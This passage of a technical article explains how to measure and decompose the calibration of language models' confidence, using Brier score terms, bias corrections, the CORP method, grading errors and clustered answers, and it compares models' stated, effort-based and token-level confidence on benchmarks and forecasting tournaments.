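For Model B with 100 answers, this is $(0.09 + 0.21)/100 = 0.003$, although the true value is zero. Confidence levels where the model by chance got more answers right than expected can't offset levels where it got fewer right, because the formula squares both differences.

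The error grows with the number of levels. Twenty levels with an average $p_k(1-p_k)$ of 0.15 would give an error of 0.015 on 200 answers. In the extreme case, every answer has its own level, so each level is either all right or all wrong, and replacing the confidence with the observed accuracy gives a perfect score. The reliability term then equals the whole Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term, even if the confidence is worthless.

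Chance also drives the observed accuracies apart, which inflates resolution. Part of this inflation cancels because the base rate comes from the same answers and moves with them. The net inflation is roughly the sum above minus $a(1-a)/N$, which for Model B is only $0.003 - 0.0024 = 0.0006$. It grows with the number of confidence levels, because the sum increases while $a(1-a)/N$ stays the same. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the standard terms therefore overstate what recalibration could achieve.

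Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out. It subtracts an estimate of the bias from the reliability term:

$$\text{corrected reliability} = \text{reliability} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,a_k(1-a_k),$$

where the sum runs over levels with at least two answers. Resolution loses the same amount, and then both resolution and uncertainty gain $a(1-a)/(N-1)$, so the total doesn't change. Ferro and Fricker also showed that no decomposition can be free of bias altogether. Corrected terms can even turn negative. Model B's graded answers match its confidence exactly, which is a little better than a calibrated model should expect, and its corrected reliability is −0.003. The sensible reading of a negative value is that the answers show no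 detectable miscalibration.

The correction works well on average. Machine-learning researchers call essentially the same subtraction "debiased ECE". Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested it on 176 classifiers in *V-ECE*. They simulated the outcomes from a fitted calibration curve, so they knew the true squared calibration error. With 15 equal-width bins, the plain estimate was typically 2.54 times the true value and the corrected one 0.97 times.

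For a single set of a few hundred answers, noise is a bigger problem than bias. Siegert ran 100 simulations of 250 forecasts at six levels, with a true reliability term of 0.034. On average, the standard formula's estimate was 0.003 too high and the corrected formula's was 0.001 too low. Both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across runs, so an error bar would have been more informative than the correction.

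The correction matters most for forecasts that are nearly calibrated. Siegert also verified ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction cut the reliability term from 0.0009 to 0.0004, so more than half of the apparent unreliability was probably an artefact, even with over 3,600 forecasts. An existing function from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center returns the standard, within-bin and bias-corrected terms together.

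### The CORP method, step by step

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins. Their method, CORP, rests on one assumption: accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. The letters stand for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based, and PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the standard way to compute the isotonic regression mentioned earlier. Here it is on ten invented answers:

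| Stated confidence | Correct? | Recalibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 0 |
| 0.4 | yes | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | no | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | no | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | yes | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | no | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | yes | 1 |
| 1.0 | yes | 1 |

1. Sort the answers by confidence and write down the share correct at each distinct value. From 0.3 to 1.0 this gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1/2, 1, 1.
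2. Go up the list. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, pool the two groups and use their joint share. The answer at 0.5 (share 0) violates the order after the one at 0.4 (share 1), so they pool to 1/2. The answer at 0.6 is lower still, and the three pool to 1/3. In the same way, the two answers at 0.8 pool with the one at 0.7 to give 2/3.
3. Stop when no share is lower than its predecessor. The shares are now the recalibrated values, and each run of equal values is a bin.
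4. Compute three Brier scores: 0.185 for the stated confidence, 0.133 for the recalibrated values, and 0.24 for stating the base rate of 0.6 every time.

The terms are differences between these scores, as in Siegert's version of the identity:

- miscalibration (the counterpart of reliability): $0.185 - 0.133 = 0.052$
- discrimination (the counterpart of resolution): $0.240 - 0.133 = 0.107$
- uncertainty: 0.240

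The three terms add up exactly, and neither of the first two can be negative. Murphy's formula with each distinct value as a level would have given a reliability of 0.135 and a resolution of 0.190 on the same ten answers, because it uses the observed accuracy at each level without adjusting for luck. When the observed accuracies are already in order, as for Models B and C, the two methods agree.

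CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it misses the information in a ranking that really is reversed. For the version of Model B with swapped labels, CORP pools everything into one bin at 0.6 and gives a discrimination of zero, while Murphy's resolution is still 0.09. CORP's figure is more useful to an overseer who intends to accept the most confident answers.

Even with the value of 0.052, these ten answers are consistent with a calibrated model. A calibrated model's expected squared error on an answer with confidence $v$ is $v(1-v)$, which averages 0.165 over the ten answers. The actual score was 0.185, which is 0.020 higher, but chance moves the score for ten such answers by about 0.056 either way.

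Consistency bands do the same check along the whole curve. Assume that the model is calibrated, and for each answer draw "right" or "wrong" at random with the stated probability. Run the pooling on the simulated grades, repeat this many times, and mark the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each confidence. The band lies around the diagonal, and only a curve that leaves it is evidence of miscalibration. With a single level the calculation is simple. If a calibrated model gives 20 answers at 90%, the band runs from 16 to 20 correct, so an observed accuracy of 80% proves nothing. With 200 answers it shrinks to roughly 86.5% to 93.5%. (Confidence bands are different. They come from simulating with the recalibrated values, lie around the estimated curve, and show where the true curve may be.)

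Pooling reduces the upward bias but does not remove it, because CORP still fits its curve to the same answers it is used to evaluate. When Berta and colleagues tested CORP, its miscalibration term exceeded the true value in 99% of cases and was typically 4.3 times too large. Many of the classifiers they tested were close to calibrated, where even a small absolute error produces a large ratio, so the ratio would be smaller for a badly overconfident language model. The overestimate also has little effect on rankings. When they ordered eight classifiers per dataset by squared calibration error, CORP's term did about as well as their own method.

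Their own method uses cross-validation. It fits the correction on four fifths of the graded answers, measures how much that correction improves the score on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. An imperfect correction improves the score less than the best possible one, so the estimate is too low on average. For squared errors, it was typically less than half the true value. Reporting both estimates gives a rough range, since CORP's is usually too high and the cross-validated one is usually too low.

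*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses CORP's curve only to diagnose forecasts, not to correct new ones. In the table, the three answers at 0.9 and 1.0 have a recalibrated value of 1, but three correct answers don't show that a fourth is certain to be correct.

### Missing numbers and repeated questions

Unlike a rain forecast, which always contains its percentage, a language model's reply may omit the requested confidence or give it in a form that a program can't read. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that with one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of its replies on three datasets. The study excluded any combination of model and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the replies had a readable confidence.

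Coverage is the share of replies with a readable confidence, and a calibration figure reported without it can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies have a readable confidence and 90% of these are correct, while only half of the other 200 are. Leaving out the 200 gives an accuracy of 90% for a model that is right 82% of the time. Filling the gaps with 50% is no better, because the model never stated that confidence. It is safer to count those replies separately, report their accuracy, and send such replies to a reviewer when the model is in use.

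Repeated answers cause a less visible problem because they make a sample look larger than it is. Researchers often ask a model the same question ten times, so 100 questions produce 1,000 answers. But a model that has one date wrong will probably get it wrong most of the ten times. A formula from survey statistics, restated in *GYROval* (2026), corrects for this by dividing the number of answers by $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the divisor is 6.4, so the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 156 independent ones.

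Answers to different questions can be correlated in the same way, for example when the questions concern the same passage or are translations of each other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed the standard error of a model's accuracy on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 0.44 points when ignoring the grouping and 1.34 points when allowing for it. Miller also calculated that if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited answers per question reduce the variance only as much as tripling the number of questions would.

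The remedy is to resample whole questions. Each round draws 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all ten answers to each drawn question, and recomputes the terms. The spread of each term over thousands of rounds gives its error bar. *MisleadQA* (2026) did this for error rates, with 10,000 rounds over 489 groups of items that shared a source, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) implements the procedure. The method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50, below which the usual grouped error bars are too small.

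Resampling adds its own chance variation, so the reliability term is higher on average in the resampled rounds than in the original data. The procedure shows the noise in the estimate but doesn't remove the bias. Cross-validation has to keep all answers to a question in the same fifth, or the correction will be tested on questions used to fit it. CORP's bands also assume independent cases, so they are too narrow when the data include several answers to the same question.

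### Errors in the grading

Everything so far takes the grades as correct. Suppose the grader flips 3% of them at random, in both directions. Of the answers at a level where the model is truly right 99% of the time, the share marked correct is

$$0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.9606 .$$

If the grader marks 3% of answers wrongly, a model that is right on 99% of the answers it gives 99% confidence looks overconfident by three points. In general, when the grader flips a share $e$ of its marks, an accuracy $a$ appears as $a + e(1-2a)$. Measured accuracies therefore move towards 50%, and the extreme ones move most, including those for the high-confidence answers that an overseer would most like to accept unread. At 30% the shift is only 1.2 points. Resolution shrinks by the factor $(1-2e)^2$, which takes Model B's from 0.09 to about 0.080. Grading more answers doesn't help, because with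 this grader the expected measured accuracy at any confidence level is at most 97%, even if the model never makes a mistake.

In principle, one can correct for the grader's errors, since $(0.9606 - 0.03)/0.94 = 0.99$. But if the grader's true error rate were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected accuracy would be 98%, with twice as many wrong answers. One would have to know the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

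Checking by hand is more practical. Out of 1,000 answers given with 99% confidence, the grader marks about 39 as wrong, and about 30 of those are actually correct. A person can reread 39 answers in an afternoon. At lower confidence levels, wrong answers marked correct matter more, so a random sample of the answers marked correct also needs rechecking.

Grading rules can also make errors more common in one direction. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) counted the model's preferred answer as correct if any of up to four wordings matched the reference. This protects right answers from overly strict text matching, but it also gives a wrong answer up to four chances to pass. If the matcher accepted 3% of wrong wordings and its errors were independent, it would accept about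 11% of wrong answers with four wordings each. Errors on four versions of one answer are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it is worth measuring.

### What a verification report should contain

- The model version, the exact prompt that asked for the confidence, and where the questions came from.
- The number of questions, of answers per question, and of groups of related questions.
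- Coverage, with the accuracy of the replies that had no readable confidence.
- Accuracy and the Brier score, next to the score of always stating the base rate.
- Reliability, resolution and uncertainty, with the method (distinct values, bins or CORP) and any bias correction.
- A reliability diagram with the number of answers at each level and consistency bands.
- Error bars from resampling whole questions.
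- The grading method, and its error rate on a sample that a person checked, separately for answers marked right and marked wrong.

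## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. This works with any chatbot, because it needs no access to the model's internals and only one reply per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues added the same request to each of their 200 four-choice questions. They asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

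*CALIBER* (2026) sets out how a confidence number's position in the reply limits what the number can depend on. A number written before the reasoning and the answer can depend only on the question, so it forecasts whether the model will get this question right. A number written afterwards can also depend on the reasoning and the answer. Suppose someone asks a model many times for the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and it gives the correct answer, Glasgow, six times in ten and York otherwise. The best number it could write beforehand is 60% every time. Afterwards, it could in principle write 100% for Glasgow and 0% for York. Asking for the number afterwards allows a higher resolution, although the model may fall far short of it.

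Researchers can also ask a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues tried this with four guesses per question in *Beyond Confidence* (2026). If only one answer can be right, the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, and anyone can check that without grading the answers.

Models can also state confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, so "very high" counted as 100%. If 93% of the answers with that label are correct, the model looks overconfident by seven points, but a researcher who counted "very high" as 93% would find it perfectly calibrated on those answers. The reliability term therefore depends on how the researcher converts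 labels to numbers, but the resolution term doesn't.

### Why the number need not match the accuracy

A model writes its confidence in the same way as the rest of its reply, one token at a time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* treats the stated confidence $v$ as a draw from

$$\pi(v \mid x, r, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning, $c$ the answer and $\pi$ the model's probability of writing $v$ next. An overseer wants to know something else, $\Pr(y = 1 \mid x, c)$, the probability that the answer is correct. A model could write "90" almost every time after answers that are correct half the time, and nothing in the way it generates text would prevent this. Training can bring the two closer together, but only if it rewards numbers that match the outcomes.

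*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that poor calibration is unsurprising, since a language model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. The paper argues for a different kind of model, trained on quantitative records. Text about confidence can still carry information about accuracy, and for some recent models it carries a good deal, but the paper's argument is a reason to check this for each new model.

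Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores candidate replies as a human rater might. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and others that such programs often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Training on these scores may raise the confidence numbers that chatbots state and worsen the reliability term.

### Early findings, and what has changed

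Research on stated confidence in language models largely goes back to three studies. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that additional training could teach a model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that even without this training, chat models that were simply asked for their confidence stated values that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In a 2024 study, Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested many ways of asking and found that stated confidence was usually too high. They suggested that models might be imitating how people express confidence. According to a summary of that study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

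The findings about calibration concern what Murphy called reliability, and later work supports some of them more than others. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, but this does not hold generally. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for all six chat models they compared. Overconfidence remains common. The link between calibration and capability has partly held up, and the best commercial models now state numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones well, at least on short multiple-choice questions.

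### Fifteen commercial models on the same questions

The evidence for this comes from ConfidenceBench, the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The first author wrote all 200 questions and has kept them private, so that models can't have seen them in training. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
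- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- word look-ups, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows selected results. The flat scores (the uncertainty terms) and the skill scores are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

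| | Accuracy | Brier | Flat score | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 | 0.198 |
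| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score among the models, but Gemini's score comes more from accuracy and Claude's more from informative confidence. Resolution equals uncertainty plus reliability minus the Brier score, and reliability can't be negative, so resolution was at least 0.079 for Claude and at least 0.040 for Gemini. Gemini was also less well calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.115 against Claude's 0.059. Gemini is the better choice for an overseer who wants the most correct answers, while Claude is probably better for one who wants to know which answers to check.

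The ECE column can't rank the best performers. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.07. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 Standard and the volunteer all scored below that, so their miscalibration may be close to zero.

Five of the 15 models failed to beat the random guesser's score of 0.1875. That is a strange baseline for a model that gets two thirds of the questions right, because such a model's flat score is higher. Claude Opus 4.1 misses the baseline but does better than its own flat score. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse than a flat forecast. On nearly every question, it stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Its reliability is poor and its resolution is low, so recalibration would make it only about as good as a flat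 forecast.

Some models declined to answer some questions, mostly word look-ups and usually because of copyright, which complicates the comparison. The benchmark counts each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Such answers are calibrated by construction, and a group of answers with 25% accuracy adds to resolution. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time and has a skill score of 0.36. If the published averages include the refusals, as the scoring rule implies, its skill score on the questions it did answer is about 0.22.

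The comparisons between versions of a model are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. More reasoning may have helped up to a point, but scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.016. Larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, as Flash-Lite scored poorly despite being among Google's most recent models in the test.

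### Asking about effort instead

Unlike ConfidenceBench, Bhattacharyya and colleagues publish the reliability and resolution terms, for 12 models on 38 tasks. They used a standard set of tasks and a hard set, each covering eight domains with an average of about 400 questions per domain. After each answer, the model rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that the answer was correct. It also rated six other things on the same scale. Three concerned competence: how much effort it had spent, how well it had understood the task, and its ability to solve it. The other three concerned feelings and goals, such as how pleasant the task was.

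These are the terms for confidence and effort on the hard tasks, with the effort scale reversed so that low effort predicts a correct answer:

| | Confidence: reliability | Confidence: resolution | Effort: reliability | Effort: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
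| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.248 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.046 |

Nobody had asked the models for probabilities, so the researchers rescaled each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a model only ever rated its confidence from 7 to 10, a 7 would count as 0% and an 8 as 33%. The reliability columns therefore reflect this rescaling as well as the models' overconfidence, and a better conversion could reduce the reliability term for either rating.

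The resolution columns are more informative, because the stretching doesn't affect them. On average, effort ratings have more than twice the resolution of confidence ratings. For Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3, the confidence ratings are nearly useless even after recalibration, while the effort ratings from the same replies are about as informative as the other models' effort ratings. An overseer with graded answers could therefore ask for both ratings in one prompt and use the grades to measure how informative each one is.

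Self-rated effort predicted errors best on tasks that require reasoning, while confidence and self-rated ability did better on tasks that mainly require recalling facts. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the ratings within each domain, confidence was most often the best predictor for GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With all domains pooled, however, effort has the higher resolution for both models on the hard tasks. Part of effort's advantage therefore probably comes from distinguishing difficult domains from easy ones, which an overseer may already be able to do. This is unlikely to explain all of the advantage, because the ratings kept much of their predictive value when the researchers controlled for outside estimates of task difficulty.

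Better ways of asking for confidence narrowed the gap. On a smaller selection of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.88 when it rated each step of its solution and 0.89 when it gave four guesses. Its plain ability rating also reached 0.89. For the two open models in this test, effort still had a much higher AUROC than every confidence format.

Combining all seven ratings worked even better, but only with a method that learned their weights from graded answers. On the hard tasks, the best such method raised AUROC by an average of 0.107 for the three commercial models and 0.169 for the nine open ones, compared with confidence alone. Simply averaging the ratings lowered AUROC by about 0.1 for both groups.

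The ratings of feelings were mostly poor predictors. Some had a fairly low reliability term, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute to ratings that stayed near the middle of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong. These ratings resemble Model A's constant confidence.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Part of the overconfidence seems to depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, each with one of the four options as a proposed answer. The option appeared as the model's earlier reply in one version and as part of the user's message in the other. The model then rated how likely the option was to be correct. The researchers repeated this for all four options, so the models rated both right and wrong answers.

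Models gave the same answer a higher confidence rating when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a verbal label. The difference also appeared in tests on mathematics problems and common misconceptions, and in a version of MMLU without answer options. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference on MMLU was 11 points for percentages and 22 for verbal labels. The wording may partly explain the difference, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

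This mainly concerns reliability. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average, but the paper doesn't report resolution. If the move lowers all ratings by a similar amount, it does what recalibration would do, so it is mainly useful to someone who has no graded answers to recalibrate with.

The experiment also shows how poor these percentages can be. Only one of the four options is correct, so always saying 25% would again score 0.1875. In the normal chat format, the six models all did worse, scoring between 0.25 and 0.70. Always saying 100% would score 0.75. The ratings for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but when the answers were shown as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the format. When they were shown as coming from the user's message, it was between 135% and 243%.

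An overseer usually sees only the answer the model chose, so these scores don't apply directly to ordinary use. But they suggest that a high rating from one of these models is weak evidence for an answer, because the model often rates the alternatives highly too.

### What developers report

Developers could publish such figures for each new model, but they rarely do. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine contain results from dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none reports calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but later reports did not. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

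Such figures would be most useful for difficult questions. The hard set of Bhattacharyya and colleagues includes 824 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, but the published terms are calculated from these questions and other tasks together. On the whole hard set, the average confidence rating (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) exceeded accuracy by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.37 for GPT-5.2 mini and 0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B. On the standard tasks, the difference was much smaller for the first two models, at −0.03 and 0.11. The developers of most of these models have since released stronger ones, to which these figures may not apply.

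### Forecasts of world events

Language models also forecast real-world events, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. This is the closest case to weather forecasting, because the outcome arrives later and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Forecasters who answer the same questions have the same uncertainty term, so their raw scores are directly comparable.

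The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round, in which the superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model (0.101). In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

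That comparison is indirect. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that they and the latest models answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty, but this adjustment becomes less certain as the human forecasts get older.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. ForecastBench gives this price to the AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system can do well by copying the price, and reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but an independent count supports the objection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026)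 examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat it either.

A system that copies the market price has the same reliability and resolution as the market. For someone who can look up the price, the right baseline is therefore the price rather than the base rate. This objection is weaker for ForecastBench's other questions, which it generates from data series such as economic statistics. A preliminary ranking on those questions placed 17 AI entries ahead of the superforecasters.

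The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having both sides answer the same questions in the same season. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots are more than bare language models. Those that Metaculus runs itself typically search the internet, produce five forecasts and submit a combination of them. A team's forecast is the median of its members' for yes/no questions, and the head-to-head score on such a question is

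$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots averaged −20.03, as if they had given the outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 they had reached −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts them at −0.26 for the following season, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from luck. The best individuals were still human, with professionals in the top four places.

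These are all total scores, so a tie on the same yes/no questions means only that the two teams have about the same resolution minus reliability. One team's forecasts might separate the outcomes better but be slightly too extreme, while the other's are better calibrated.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models change their forecasts when relevant news arrives, which is one requirement for resolution. They gave small open models 1,613 pairs of a question and a later news item. The models often moved their forecasts in the right direction, but by much less than the Metaculus community did. The study compared the models with human forecasts, not with outcomes. Its largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's top-ranked systems.

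A good record of forecasting world events doesn't show that a model can tell which of its own answers are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives half of a set of events a 10% chance and the other half a 90% chance, and is perfectly calibrated. Half of all the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.16 and the Brier score is 0.09. If each forecast is restated as an answer with a confidence, "10%" becomes "no, 90% sure" and "90%" becomes "yes, 90% sure", so right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

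| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecasts of the events | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| As confidence in the answers | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose a forecaster gives every event either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, and these probabilities are well calibrated. If we rewrite each forecast as a yes-or-no answer with a stated confidence, every answer carries 90% confidence and one in ten is wrong. The Brier score stays the same, but resolution falls to zero because right and wrong answers carry the same confidence. The forecaster's skill at telling events that will happen from events that won't now counts as accuracy.

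## Confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples and hidden states

Even when a model writes "90" after nearly every answer, other data may help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, its answers may vary when a question is repeated, and its internal values may differ between familiar and unfamiliar topics. Researchers have derived confidence scores from each of these. In some tests the scores have at least twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, but most of these methods need access that a chatbot's users don't have.

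### The probability of an answer's tokens

Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If an answer to question $x$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_j \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. This is 0.9 in both cases, but it is no longer the probability of any particular event.

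Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model splits its probability evenly among these three, each gets a third, even though the model never names another city.

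Multiple-choice questions avoid both difficulties, because the answer is a single letter. The researcher still has to decide whether to divide the letter's probability by the total for all valid letters. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "B", 0.1 to the other letters together and 0.6 to words that would open a sentence. The confidence in B is 0.3 without the division and 0.75 with it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, this choice changed the ECE by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066. (The average was 0.114 when the researchers used one rule throughout to identify the model's answer.)

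The text before the answer matters just as much. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and measured the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the AUROC gain came from the instruction to give a short answer. A chat model probably tends to reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word reply such as "Glasgow" is unlikely whether or not the model can answer correctly.

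The models' stated confidence in these answers had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of token-level confidence measured after one prompt and lower than that measured after the other. The natural choice for measuring token-level confidence is the prompt that produced the answer. Anyone who compares the two kinds of confidence should at least report which prompt they used.

### Token probabilities before and after post-training

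There is good reason to expect these probabilities to be calibrated in a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Its training penalty is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This score is strictly proper, so a base model that systematically gives 70% to continuations that occur 60% of the time could lower its penalty by giving them a lower probability.

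Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and rewards other things, such as replies that human raters prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. Token probabilities could still be useful after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its answers at that level of confidence.

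Later results are mixed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reported an ECE of 0.212 for GPT-4o and reduced it to 0.070 by using a much smaller pre-trained model as a reference. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and found that the post-trained ones had better ECE and AUROC at every size and with all three confidence methods tested. Post-training can evidently help or hurt calibration, so the result for one model family is weak evidence about another.

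### A true/false check and an average over digits

Researchers can also have a model check an answer it has already given. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, describes one such check, called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "True", which is a single token, so the answer's length does not enter the calculation. The check worked better when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. Anthropic's researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, without reference to any particular proposed answer. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

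Token probabilities can also refine a stated number. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* replaces the written number with the average

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units}=d).$$

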